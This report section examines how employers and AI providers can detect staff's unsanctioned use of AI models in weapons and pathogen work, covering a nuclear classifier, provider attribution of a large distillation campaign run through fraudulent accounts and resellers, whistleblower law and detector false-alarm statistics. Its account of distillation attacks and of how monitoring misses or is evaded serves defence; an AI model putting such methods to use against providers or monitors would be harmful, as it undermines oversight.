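The best-documented example is a nuclear classifier that Anthropic developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, published in 2025, describes the design. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic built the list into a classifier and generated hundreds of artificial prompts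 to test it (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear*), and the NNSA checked whether the scores were right. Because the prompts were artificial, Anthropic did not have to share users' chats and the NNSA did not have to share secrets.

The classifier flagged 94.8% of the concerning prompts and none of the harmless ones, and it labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These three numbers also reveal the mix of prompts. If p is the share that were concerning, and every error was a missed one, then

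1 − 0.962 = p · (1 − 0.948), so p ≈ 0.73

Only about 80 of the 300 test prompts were harmless. With no false alarms among those 80, the actual false positive rate could still be about 4%, which would be far too high for real traffic, where almost every conversation is harmless.

Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of real Claude traffic. News from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations at once, correctly labelled them harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but the testers were using deliberately alarming prompts.

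The classifier is designed to detect people seeking weapons knowledge, while a weapons laboratory also worries about staff who give that knowledge away. A physicist's question about a real design might trigger it, but the provider could easily mistake the physicist for an amateur. The NNSA also limited the list to a classification level it could share with Anthropic, so the classifier may not recognise more highly classified details.

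Human reviewers check some of what the software flags. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* reports that OpenAI uses both automated systems and people, and focuses on patterns of behaviour rather than single exchanges. Anthropic logs all human access to data it retains under the 30-day rule, and the reviewers cannot alter the log. A provider's reviewers can judge whether a request is dangerous, but would rarely know whether a pathogen laboratory has authorised it.

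Two new systems send safety alerts to the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September 2026, describes a design in which the customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud storage. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of that data for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. The software sends alerts straight to the customer's security staff. OpenAI's equivalent, Private Safety Processing, gives the customer the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the category and severity.

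These alerts could be an improvement for a defence contractor because they reach people who know what each employee is allowed to do. An alert about stolen credentials might also expose someone who has taken a company access key to use elsewhere. However, both systems are too new to have published detection rates, and they cover only the accounts the company has bought.

### Tracing accounts to an organisation

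Providers can also link accounts that appear unrelated. The clearest public case is in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), where distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to three Chinese AI laboratories: DeepSeek (over 150,000 exchanges), Moonshot AI (over 3.4 million) and MiniMax (over 13 million).

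The company compared IP addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the accounts. For DeepSeek, it found synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and traced accounts to particular researchers. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, the timing fitted its public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own systems.

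The accounts had reached Claude partly through resellers that mixed their traffic with other customers' requests, and one reseller's network had over 20,000 accounts. A provider may therefore be able to identify an employer even when neither the account name nor the direct connection reveals it. However, Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, and it did not publish the underlying data, so outsiders cannot check its attributions.

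These campaigns were also much easier to find than one employee's use would be, because they averaged nearly 700 exchanges per account and repeated similar prompts across hundreds of accounts. A biologist who asks a model for help with one experiment produces no such pattern. Although the case is good evidence that providers can trace organised use, it is weak evidence that they would trace an individual to an employer.

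### Vetted access

Some providers reserve certain models for organisations they have approved. Anthropic limits Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved partners and tells customers who want access to such models to ask their account team. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* explains how organisations and academic laboratories can request access to GPT-Rosalind, the company's model for the life sciences.

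Under vetted access, the provider knows before the work starts which institution is responsible for the accounts, and the institution knows which staff should have them. If a conversation about a dangerous pathogen triggers an alert, the provider can ask the institution whether the work is approved instead of guessing from the text. The institution can also compare the active accounts with its list of approved users.

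An access programme for approved biologists may do more to reduce unsanctioned use than to detect it, because it gives them a permitted way to do legitimate work that ordinary safety filters refuse. Its records don't include employees who never join, and approval for one model doesn't show what staff do with another.

### Whether a provider may or must tell the employer

For a company account, the employer is the provider's customer, and the contract normally lets it see the account's records. OpenAI tells users that the administrators of a business account may access their content. The employer still has to obey the law on monitoring employees.

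For personal accounts in the United States, the main law is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which treats the content of communications differently from other records about a customer. A provider that the Act covers may not voluntarily give content to an outsider, such as an employer, unless an exception applies, the most relevant being the user's consent. The provider may give other records, such as those showing that an account exists and when it was used, to anyone except a government body. So it could lawfully tell a private weapons contractor that an employee has an account, but would generally need consent, an emergency or legal process to tell a federal agency the same thing.

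How far the Act applies to chatbots is unsettled. Congress wrote it for email and for companies that store or process data on a customer's behalf. Part of its protection covers content that a provider holds solely to supply those services, so a provider that may also use chats to train its models might fall outside that part. A cautious provider would probably assume that the Act applies.

An employer cannot easily get around the Act by suing, because US courts have generally found that it has no exception for civil subpoenas. A company in a lawsuit usually has to demand the chats from the employee, who can export them from the account. Criminal investigators can obtain content with a warrant, and can require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable once, while they seek one. Since a provider may delete a chat within 30 days of the user's request, an employer that suspects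 a crime has good reason to contact the authorities quickly.

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a provider normally processes personal data from a company account on the employer's instructions, so it can give the employer the records. For a personal account, the provider decides how to use the data and needs its own legal basis to share it. The most likely basis is a legitimate interest, which the provider must weigh against the employee's rights. The provider must also tell users who may receive their data. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) acknowledges that users can object when the company relies on legitimate interests. Sharing the full text of an employee's private chats would be much harder to justify than confirming that a work email address has an account.

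If someone registers with an employer's email address, OpenAI's American and European policies both allow the company to tell the employer that the account exists and to share certain account information. Both policies also allow wider disclosure to third parties, within the law, for example when OpenAI decides that someone has broken its terms or when it wants to protect public safety. This might cover warning a pathogen laboratory about one of its staff, but OpenAI does not promise to do so in either policy.

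Neither the Stored Communications Act nor the GDPR generally requires a provider to tell an employer about an employee's personal account, so employers should not treat a provider's silence as evidence that nothing has happened.

### Reporting totals instead of names

A provider could tell an employer how much unsanctioned use it sees without naming anyone. For example, it could count the personal accounts that connected from the network at each of a research institute's three sites in one month, and how many of those accounts had a biology safety flag. It would withhold any count below ten to protect individuals. This hypothetical example assumes that each account appears at only one site.

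| Site | Personal accounts active | Accounts with a biology flag |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 140 | 12 |
| Teaching laboratory | 45 | Withheld |
| High-containment laboratory | 16 | Withheld |
| Whole institute | 201 | Withheld |

Suppose the true numbers of flagged accounts in the two laboratories are 4 and 3. The institute's total is 19, well above the limit, but the provider has to withhold it too. Otherwise the institute could subtract 12 from 19 and learn that the two laboratories had 7 flagged accounts between them, which is below the limit. Comparing one month's report with the next can reveal small numbers in the same way.

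The institute learns that 16 personal accounts were active in its most sensitive building. It cannot tell whether they were used for work, but it could reasonably respond with training, a network restriction or a rule about phones. It does not learn about the three flagged accounts there, which matter most. Small counts are the most likely to identify someone, and in a high-containment laboratory they are also the most important to investigate. Totals can help an employer decide where to put controls but are a poor way to find a particular person.

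A report of this kind could also cover some use at home if the provider included later activity from any account that had connected from the office even once. The employer would learn more, but the report would intrude further on employees' privacy. The main providers do not appear to offer such reports.

### Where provider records run out

Each provider can report only on its own services. An employer that searches for Claude accounts learns nothing about its staff's use of ChatGPT or Gemini, and may need a separate contract with each provider before it can search.

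When an employee uses a model through an intermediary, the provider's customer is the intermediary. The provider may have the prompts but no record of who wrote them. The intermediary knows the user, but it may keep few records or be accountable to no one the employer can reach. Records can be split in a similar way when a cloud company resells the model. Anthropic also applies its 30-day retention minimum to its most capable models on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, but the cloud company may be the one that knows whose account was used.

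Under a zero-retention contract, the provider keeps no content to examine later. Anthropic generally rules out these contracts for its most capable models, but is temporarily exempting eligible customers until its new monitoring system is ready. OpenAI still offers them. An employer that chooses zero retention for privacy should keep its own logs, since it may otherwise have no record of what its staff asked.

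Classified networks are separate from the internet, so a model running on one normally sends nothing back to its commercial developer. The organisation that runs the network has to keep and examine the logs itself, much as AI developers do when their staff use the company's own models. When an employee runs an open-weight model on their own machine, no provider can see that use or report it to the employer.

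## Reports from colleagues and whistleblowers

Colleagues may know about unsanctioned use that leaves no record an employer could obtain. People are often the only source of evidence about private phones, home computers and instructions from managers. But they report only part of what they notice, and the laws that protect them mostly cover reports of lawbreaking and public danger, not breaches of an employer's AI policy.

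### What people notice

Suppose a technician at a pathogen laboratory sees a colleague use a private phone to photograph a restricted protocol on a screen, then read a chatbot's answer. None of this appears in the laboratory's logs, but the technician knows who did it, when, and which document they photographed.

Other signs are weaker. A weapons engineer might hand in a long analysis overnight and be unable to explain its assumptions, or a script might appear in a shared folder in a style that nobody on the team uses. Either could come from an unapproved model, an approved one or a helpful friend. Work of unexplained origin is a good reason to ask its author how it was produced, but weak grounds for an accusation.

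When a manager orders unsanctioned use, technical evidence can point to the wrong person. If a team leader tells an analyst to run a draft through a forbidden tool to meet a deadline, the logs will show the analyst's laptop and account. Only the people who heard the instruction can connect the use to the team leader.

Colleagues also miss much unsanctioned use. They cannot see what someone does while working alone at home, and when they glance at a screen they can rarely tell a work account from a personal one on the same website. Staff who use unapproved tools themselves have an obvious reason to keep quiet.

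### How much tips detect

No one seems to have measured how often colleagues report unsanctioned AI use. The best large body of evidence on tips concerns fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE, 2026), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of them, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so employee tips uncovered roughly a quarter of the cases (0.43 × 0.55 ≈ 0.24).

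A more detailed table in the study breaks down losses by detection method but covers only 1,044 cases. Tips account for 341 of these (33%). The study does not explain the difference, but the table may include only cases with a known loss. Selected rows appear below, with the typical duration of the fraud added from another part of the study.

| How the fraud came to light | Cases (of 1,044) | Median duration |
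|---|---|---|
| Tip | 341 | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 162 | 12 months |
| Management review | 145 | 12 months |
| Automated transaction or data monitoring | 50 | 7 months |
| Surveillance or monitoring | 34 | 6 months |
| Confession | 16 | 14 months |

Tips uncovered far more frauds than automated monitoring did, but the frauds uncovered by tips had usually gone on for longer. An employer worried about a single disclosure of a weapons design can't safely wait a year for someone to speak up.

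Organisations with a formal reporting mechanism had a median loss of $100,000 and a median duration of 11 months, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. Organisations with hotlines also tend to have better controls of other kinds, which may explain some of the gap.

None of these figures measures recall, because the study includes only frauds that somebody discovered. If organisations discovered one fraud in five, tips would have caught 43% of that fifth, or less than 9% of all frauds.

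Tips would probably expose a smaller share of unsanctioned AI use than of fraud. Money goes missing in a fraud, and most people recognise fraud as wrong, whereas many see nothing wrong with asking a chatbot for help. Customers and vendors supplied almost a third of the fraud tips, but they would not notice a physicist using an unapproved model. However, well-meaning users often make no effort to hide their use from nearby colleagues.

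Older research on insider threats suggests that colleagues are more likely to know about a problem than to be willing to report it. A 2004 study by the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University of insider attacks on US financial firms found that other people usually knew something about the insider's plans or activities. Research for the US Defense Department from about the same time found that co-workers were more willing to report behaviour clearly linked to security than ambiguous warning signs. An employer that wants staff to report unsanctioned AI use should therefore explain why a particular use is dangerous, with examples from their own work.

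### Who is reporting whom

A useful reporting channel has to handle three quite different kinds of report.

| Kind of report | Example | Suitable recipient | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | A biologist realises that a table pasted into a chatbot contained unpublished pathogen data | A security contact who can act the same day | Fear of punishment |
| Report by a colleague | The technician describes the phone and the protocol | An investigator outside the team | Loyalty, or doubt about what happened |
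| Protected disclosure about management | An analyst reports that a team leader orders staff to use a forbidden tool | A board member, inspector general or other authority independent of the manager | Retaliation |

A self-report usually gives the employer the most information, because the employee knows what they sent and can often still export the chat. The law forbids reprisals for some reports, called protected disclosures. Whether a report qualifies depends on its content and who receives it, so calling a channel a "whistleblower hotline" does not protect every report made through it.

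A colleague's report can also become a disclosure about management. If the technician's supervisor tells the technician to forget about the phone, the supervisor's conduct becomes part of the problem, and the report has to go to someone else.

### What happens to a report

People differ in how they prefer to report. In the fraud study, whistleblowers who used a formal mechanism chose a web form in 46% of cases, email in 34% and a telephone hotline in 23%. Those who went to a person instead most often chose their direct supervisor (32%). Supervisors therefore need to know where to send reports and not to question people themselves. The technician's form should have fields for what they saw directly, what they inferred, and when and where it happened, with an instruction not to attach the protocol.

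**Protecting identity.** The European Union's Whistleblower Directive (*Directive (EU) 2019/1937*) normally allows only authorised staff to learn who made a report, or any detail that could identify the reporter, unless the reporter consents. This is difficult in a high-containment laboratory. If only two people were on shift, asking one of them about "Tuesday at three o'clock" reveals that the other made the report. The investigator can reduce this risk by looking for other evidence first, such as door records, and by asking about phone use across the whole week. The employer also has to keep its monitoring tools from recording who opened the reporting form.

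**Triage.** The recipient first checks whether sensitive material is still at risk, for example because the reported colleague plans to repeat the experiment that evening. They also check whether the colleague had an exception to the rule, and whether anyone named in the report could influence the investigation. A report about a restricted protocol needs attention within hours. If the colleague had only asked a chatbot to tidy a holiday request, a reminder from the supervisor would be enough.

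Investigators should save the evidence the employer already holds before they speak to the colleague, including door records, network logs and the version of the protocol that was on the screen. Once approached, the colleague may delete the chat, and the provider's copy will usually disappear within about a month. A report does not by itself entitle the employer to search a private phone, but the investigator can ask the colleague to export the conversation. The Directive also requires investigators to delete personal data that is clearly irrelevant to the report.

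**Feedback.** The Directive requires an organisation to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of that acknowledgement. The laboratory could tell the technician that it has investigated and changed its rule on phones, without revealing how it disciplined the colleague. A reporter who hears nothing may reasonably assume that nobody acted. If an outside authority also fails to act in time, the Directive can protect a reporter who then makes the matter public.

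### Where reporting breaks down

Retaliation can be obvious, such as dismissal, or hard to prove, such as a dull assignment or a poor reference. The Directive forbids all of these. It also shifts the burden of proof. Once a reporter shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it had a legitimate reason. This helps most with formal decisions and does little when colleagues stop speaking to the technician at lunch.

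Malicious reports are a particular risk with AI use because the accusation is easy to make and hard to disprove. A rival for promotion could claim to have seen a chatbot on someone's phone, and the accused would have no chat log to offer as a defence. The Directive requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information, but it protects those who make honest mistakes on reasonable grounds. It also gives the accused the presumption of innocence, the right to be heard and the right to see their file. Anonymous reports, which made up 14% of the tips in the fraud study, are harder to test unless the channel lets the investigator reply with questions.

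Secrecy rules limit where people can take a report. An account of how someone leaked classified material may itself contain classified information, which ordinary email inboxes and commercial hotlines are not authorised to hold. Even an investigator with a security clearance may not have access to the programme involved. The reporter can usually describe the event first ("a colleague photographed a screen in room 4") and give the technical details later, in a secure room, to someone cleared to hear them. Employers should explain this in advance, because a frightened employee is unlikely to work it out alone.

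### US law for contractors and grantees

Section 4701 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* protects employees of US defence contractors, subcontractors and grantees from reprisal. They must reasonably believe that they have evidence of one of the following:

- gross mismanagement of a Defense Department contract or grant, gross waste of the department's funds, or abuse of authority
- a violation of a law, rule or regulation related to such a contract or grant
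- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

The report must also go to a listed recipient, such as a member of Congress, an inspector general, law enforcement, or a contractor employee whose job includes investigating or addressing misconduct.

Suppose an engineer reports that a colleague pasted controlled unclassified information (CUI) into a personal chatbot account. CUI is US government information that is not classified but that rules still require people to protect. Defence contracts commonly set security requirements for systems that hold it, so section 4701 would probably protect the engineer if they reported the incident to the security office. It might not if they told only a team leader who had no responsibility for handling misconduct. If the colleague had pasted in a published press release instead, they would have broken company policy but probably no regulation,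 and section 4701 would not protect the engineer.

An engineer who suffers a reprisal has three years to complain to the Defense Department's Inspector General. The Inspector General normally has 180 days to investigate, and the head of the agency then has 30 days to decide whether to order a remedy, such as reinstatement with back pay. If 210 days pass without an order, the engineer can go to court. An agreed extension can add up to six months to that wait, which is hard on an engineer who has lost their salary.

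Section 4701 also excludes the intelligence agencies. It does not protect a contractor's employee whose disclosure concerns an intelligence agency's activities, or who discovered the problem while working for one. Employees doing some of the most secret work therefore have to rely on other laws. *Pilot program for enhancement of contractor protection from reprisal* (2025), a similar section of the U.S. Code, covers other federal contracts and grants. It could, for example, protect staff at a university pathogen laboratory with a federal grant who report that a colleague's use of a model created a specific danger to public health.

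### False Claims Act suits

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the US government's behalf when a company knowingly submits false claims for payment, and receive a share of any money recovered. *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act Risk*, an article by the law firm Shumaker, describes a recent case in which Rachel Tenney, a former Honeywell employee, alleged that a business unit had failed to meet the security requirements of a defence contract. In September 2026 Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518, of which Tenney receives about $375,823, or 18%. The settlement did not establish liability, and the government did not allege a data breach. The case number dates from 2022, so reaching a settlement took about four years.

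The US Justice Department recovered more than $52 million in nine cybersecurity settlements under the Act in the 2025 fiscal year. The largest that Shumaker describes, for $8.4 million, involved the defence contractor Raytheon. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, notes that the settlement also resolved a whistleblower's allegations, and that the company that had bought the business involved became liable as well. Such settlements don't always depend on insiders, since the case against the contractor LOGZONE began with the government's own assessment.

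None of the settlements that Shumaker describes concerned AI. In the nearest parallel, the contractor MORSECORP paid $4.6 million and admitted using an outside email host that did not meet the required security standard. An unapproved chatbot that holds CUI could raise a similar problem.

A single colleague's use would rarely support a suit, because the Act punishes false claims to the government and the company may not have known about the use. The case would be stronger if managers knew that staff regularly put CUI into an unapproved service but kept certifying that the company met its security requirements. A possible reward could encourage an employee to report this, but the employer would get no warning because such suits begin under seal.

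### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53*, which became law in September 2025, protects some employees of companies that develop frontier models. These "covered employees" are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a theft of model weights that causes damage. The developer may not retaliate against them for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the law's transparency rules. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident of certain kinds will seriously harm more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

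Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, update the reporter every month and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report does not receive it. Excluding the accused is a good rule for any organisation, since senior people can break AI policies too.

SB 53 would be unlikely to protect an employee of a large AI developer who reports a research colleague for pasting unreleased training code into a rival's chatbot. The leak may badly hurt the company, but the danger to the public is probably far below the law's threshold. SB 53 could apply if staff used an unreleased model for work on a biological weapon, or if the company had published a safety framework that required controls on internal use and then ignored it. California's general whistleblower law is often more useful because it protects any employee who reports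 what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, which might include theft of trade secrets.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several gaps. Neither law covers independent contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous abilities. Employees can sue for damages if their employer retaliates, but the state can fine the employer only $10,000, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. LawAI also notes that SB 53 lets anyone who reports in good faith use the internal channel, but protects them from retaliation only if they had "reasonable cause". An employee could therefore use the channel correctly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53.

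### European protections

The EU Whistleblower Directive covers employees and others, including contractors' staff, volunteers, trainees and former employees. Organisations with at least 50 workers generally have to provide an internal reporting channel. The Directive protects only reports about breaches of EU law in listed areas, including public health, nuclear safety, data protection and the security of information systems. Member states can extend protection further in their national laws.

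The Directive would probably protect a hospital scientist who reports a colleague for uploading patients' records to an unapproved chatbot, because the upload may breach data protection law. It probably would not protect an engineer who reports a colleague for uploading the company's own component drawing, unless national law goes further. It also does not change national rules on classified information or member states' powers over national security, so staff in the workplaces where a leak could do the most harm have the least certainty of protection.

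The EU's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, has its own reporting tool. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) dates its launch to the end of November 2025 and lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among its intended users. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page describes a secure inbox through which an anonymous reporter can answer follow-up questions, which solves one of the main problems with anonymous tips.

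The EU's AI whistleblower tool is for reporting breaches of the AI Act, but a colleague who uses an unapproved model normally breaks only the employer's rules. The tool is much better suited to reports that a model developer has concealed a breach of its own duties under the Act. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, says the AI Office will advise people on whether the tool is appropriate and refer other cases to national authorities. According to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, legal protection from retaliation was due to apply to the tool's users only from August 2026, so earlier users had to rely mainly on confidentiality.

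### The dismissals at OpenAI

Legal protection helps only if staff believe they can safely use it. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details.

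The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident, although talking to METR was part of his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

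The public evidence does not establish which account is right, and nobody has published a survey of whether OpenAI's staff now speak less freely. The case did not concern unsanctioned model use, but it is relevant because a person who reports a leak often has to handle sensitive information to describe it. If staff think the employer might treat this as a violation, some will stay silent, even if the employer would never do so. An AI developer could reduce that fear by stating in writing what staff may tell investigators and outside evaluators, and by having someone independent review any dismissal of a person who recently raised a concern.

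### Whether to forgive people who report themselves

An employer could promise not to punish staff who report their own unsanctioned use. The benefit is faster reporting, since a biologist who reports a mistake within the hour can help limit the damage. But people may break the rule more readily if they know they can confess afterwards.

A simple model helps to weigh the two. Let q be the chance that the employer would discover the use anyway, F the penalty in that case, and s the penalty after a self-report. An employee who cares only about punishment will report when

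s < q · F

Suppose the penalty for undisclosed use is a 40-day unpaid suspension, and the employer discovers 5% of such use. The expected penalty for staying silent is then two days, so even a three-day suspension for confessing would keep this employee quiet. Offering complete forgiveness removes an expected penalty of only two days, so the employer gives up little deterrence. For use on a private phone at home, where the chance of discovery, q, is close to zero, the employer gives up almost none.

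Real people also feel guilt, shame and fear for their careers, and they don't know q. The model leaves out the benefit of breaking the rule. An engineer could get a complete design analysis from an outside AI model, report it the next morning and keep the result, but the disclosure of information to the outside model could not be undone. Unlimited amnesty would therefore be a mistake at a weapons laboratory.

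Direct evidence on amnesties for AI use seems to be lacking. Confessions accounted for under 2% of the cases in the fraud study's table, but fraudsters have much more to lose than someone who pasted the wrong paragraph. Companies sometimes respond to leniency. Shumaker describes a 2025 settlement in which the contractor Aero Turbine and its owner voluntarily disclosed security failings, fixed them and cooperated. They reportedly paid about 1.5 times the government's damages instead of the usual two. However, a company with lawyers and regular audits is a poor guide to how a nervous laboratory assistant would behave.

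The best candidates for amnesty are employees who did not know the rule or made a careless mistake. There are probably many of them, since not knowing the rule was common in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues. An employer could forgive a first offence if the employee reports it fully within, say, three days and before any investigation begins. It could exclude deliberate transfers of classified or dangerous material and keep a firm penalty for concealment. The policy should also state that the employer cannot promise immunity from prosecution, protect a security clearance or withhold a report that the law requires it to make to the government.

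## False alarms, corroboration and response

An employer that finds a sign of unsanctioned use has to decide whether the use actually occurred and how to respond. Few employees put dangerous material through an outside model, so even a good detector can flag more innocent people than guilty ones. Requiring further evidence removes most of these false alarms, but also some of the real cases.

### Why a good detector mostly flags innocent people

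In a hypothetical example, a weapons contractor has 5,000 staff, and in one month 50 of them put restricted work through an unapproved model. Its detector has 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate, so it flags 40 of the 50 and 99 of the other 4,950. Only 40 of the 139 people flagged have broken the rule, which is a precision of 29%.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. If M means that a person misused a model and F means that the detector flagged them, then

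P(M | F) = P(F | M) · P(M) / [P(F | M) · P(M) + P(F | not M) · P(not M)]

= 0.80 × 0.01 / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) ≈ 0.29

P(M) is the base rate, the share of staff who misuse models. People who ignore it tend to assume that a detector with 80% recall is right about 80% of the people it flags, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

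*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argued that false alarms are the limiting factor for a system that detects intruders. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) said that the problem remained and that people in the field still lacked a clear idea of how low a false alarm rate has to be.

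The answer depends on how common the misuse is. The table applies the contractor's detector to different numbers of offenders.

| Staff who misuse models (of 5,000) | Offenders flagged | Innocent people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| 50 | 40 | 99 | 29% |
| 500 | 400 | 90 | 82% |
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 60 | 96% |

If the employee surveys are roughly right, everyday shadow AI belongs near the bottom of the table, where false alarms are a minor problem. Disclosures of weapons designs or pathogen data presumably belong near the top. A supplier could truthfully report high precision for a product tested on ordinary office use, yet the product could be wrong about nearly everyone it flags for serious misuse.

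An employer can raise the base rate by checking only where misuse is more likely. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests limiting checks for impersonation to high-value decisions. In its example, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of genuine interactions has a precision of 47.6% if 1% of interactions are attacks, but only 8.3% if 0.1% are. The contractor could similarly concentrate on uploads from its restricted folders, since a larger share of those would break a rule.

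### Adding a second signal

The contractor could add a second signal, such as an alert from its content inspection software, with 60% recall and a 5% false positive rate. We assume for now that the two signals are independent, meaning that among offenders, and separately among innocent people, one signal's result doesn't change the probability of the other's. The contractor can act when both signals appear, or when either does.

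| Rule | Offenders flagged (of 50) | Innocent people flagged (of 4,950) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First signal alone | 40 | 99 | 29% | 80% |
| Both signals | 24 | 5 | 83% | 48% |
| Either signal | 46 | 342 | 12% | 92% |

Requiring both signals removes about 94 false accusations and loses 16 real cases. A quick way to judge a signal is to divide its recall by its false positive rate, which shows how much it multiplies the odds of misuse. Here the odds start at 1 to 99. The first signal multiplies them by 40 and the second by 12:

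(1 / 99) × 40 × 12 ≈ 4.8

Odds of 4.8 to 1 are a probability of about 83%.

Signals from one device are rarely independent. A proxy log and an endpoint scan may both record the same connection, and if the contractor's catalogue wrongly lists the address as an AI service, both will be wrong. An approved script that contacts a model could also set off both. Suppose that, for reasons like these, the second signal appears for half of the 99 innocent people already flagged, instead of 5%. The contractor would then have 24 real cases and about 50 false ones. Precision would be 33%, hardly better than with one signal, and recall would still fall to 48%. The most useful second signal comes from a source that fails for different reasons, such as a colleague's report or a provider's account records.

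A rule that always requires two signals also misses people who leave only one trace. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) simulates a company with three insiders, one of them a careless developer whose only offence was putting a password or access key into shared code. A two-signal rule could never catch this, so Flynt ran a separate check for single events that are serious enough by themselves. For a pathogen laboratory, one such event would be an outgoing prompt containing the text of a planted marker document.

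### Looking more than once

Repeated checks can make up for a weak detector. If each check has a chance p of finding an activity and the checks are independent, then k checks find it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

In the endpoint tests, the measured probability that a single scan would find one intermittent agent was 0.38. At that rate, three scans would find the agent with probability 1 − 0.62³ ≈ 0.76, if the scans are independent.

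Scans on a fixed schedule can break the assumption of independence. In one set of tests, Canale and Soulis ran that agent five times and scanned it three times per run, at nearly the same moments in each run. All 15 scans missed it, which would happen less than once in 1,000 attempts if the scans were independent. The agent's calls were as regular as the scans, so the scans in each run happened at almost the same point in its cycle, when the connection had just closed. Scanning at random times avoids this and requires no extra scans.

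False alarms also accumulate. If the contractor's 2% false positive rate applied independently each month, the detector would flag 22% of innocent staff, or more than 1,000 people, at least once in a year. In practice it would probably flag fewer people but do so repeatedly, because the same approved script or background program would keep triggering it. Recording the explanation the first time would prevent many repeat alarms.

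### Alert fatigue

At an assumed two hours each, checking the contractor's 139 cases would occupy almost two full-time analysts, while checking only the 29 cases with both signals would take one analyst about a week and a half. Analysts who review too many false alerts start to miss real ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) proposes tracking the share of alerts that nobody makes a decision on. Employers should watch this figure because unread alerts don't help them detect unsanctioned use.

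*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one monitoring tool at one company produced 15,060 alerts in a week. The researchers tested whether simple assumptions could be used to rank real attacks near the top of a long list of alerts. They gave an alert a higher score if its rule was more severe, if many alerts or many different kinds of alert occurred close together, if its type was rare, or if it did not recur at regular intervals.

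Across eight datasets, the combined score had an average 0.92 chance of ranking a randomly chosen real alert above a randomly chosen false one, compared with 0.87 for the best single assumption and 0.72 for severity alone. This ranking would greatly help an analyst with time for only 30 alerts a day, but most of the top 30 could still be false if real alerts are rare, because the measure does not depend on the base rate. The datasets also contained cyberattacks, which often involve several unusual steps. An employee who pastes one paragraph into a chatbot may produce only a single unremarkable alert, and a home-made script that sends data to a model every hour would rank lower because its activity is regular.

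### What insider-threat research has found

Research on insider threats is more relevant because it also concerns rare misconduct by people with legitimate access. Most of it uses synthetic data, because few employers will publish records of their staff.

*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) tested a system that raises an alarm only when it has corroborating evidence. On the CERT dataset, the field's standard benchmark, requiring corroboration reduced false alarms from about 80 a day to about 6. The system found 81% of the insiders, and 58% of the people it flagged were insiders. The paper describes the dataset as real, but Flynt notes that it is synthetic.

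Its base rate also favours detection, with 70 insiders among 1,000 employees in the version used. The results correspond to flagging 57 insiders and 42 innocent people, a false positive rate of about 4.5%. At the invented contractor, where 1% of staff are offenders, only about 15% of the people flagged by the same system would be offenders.

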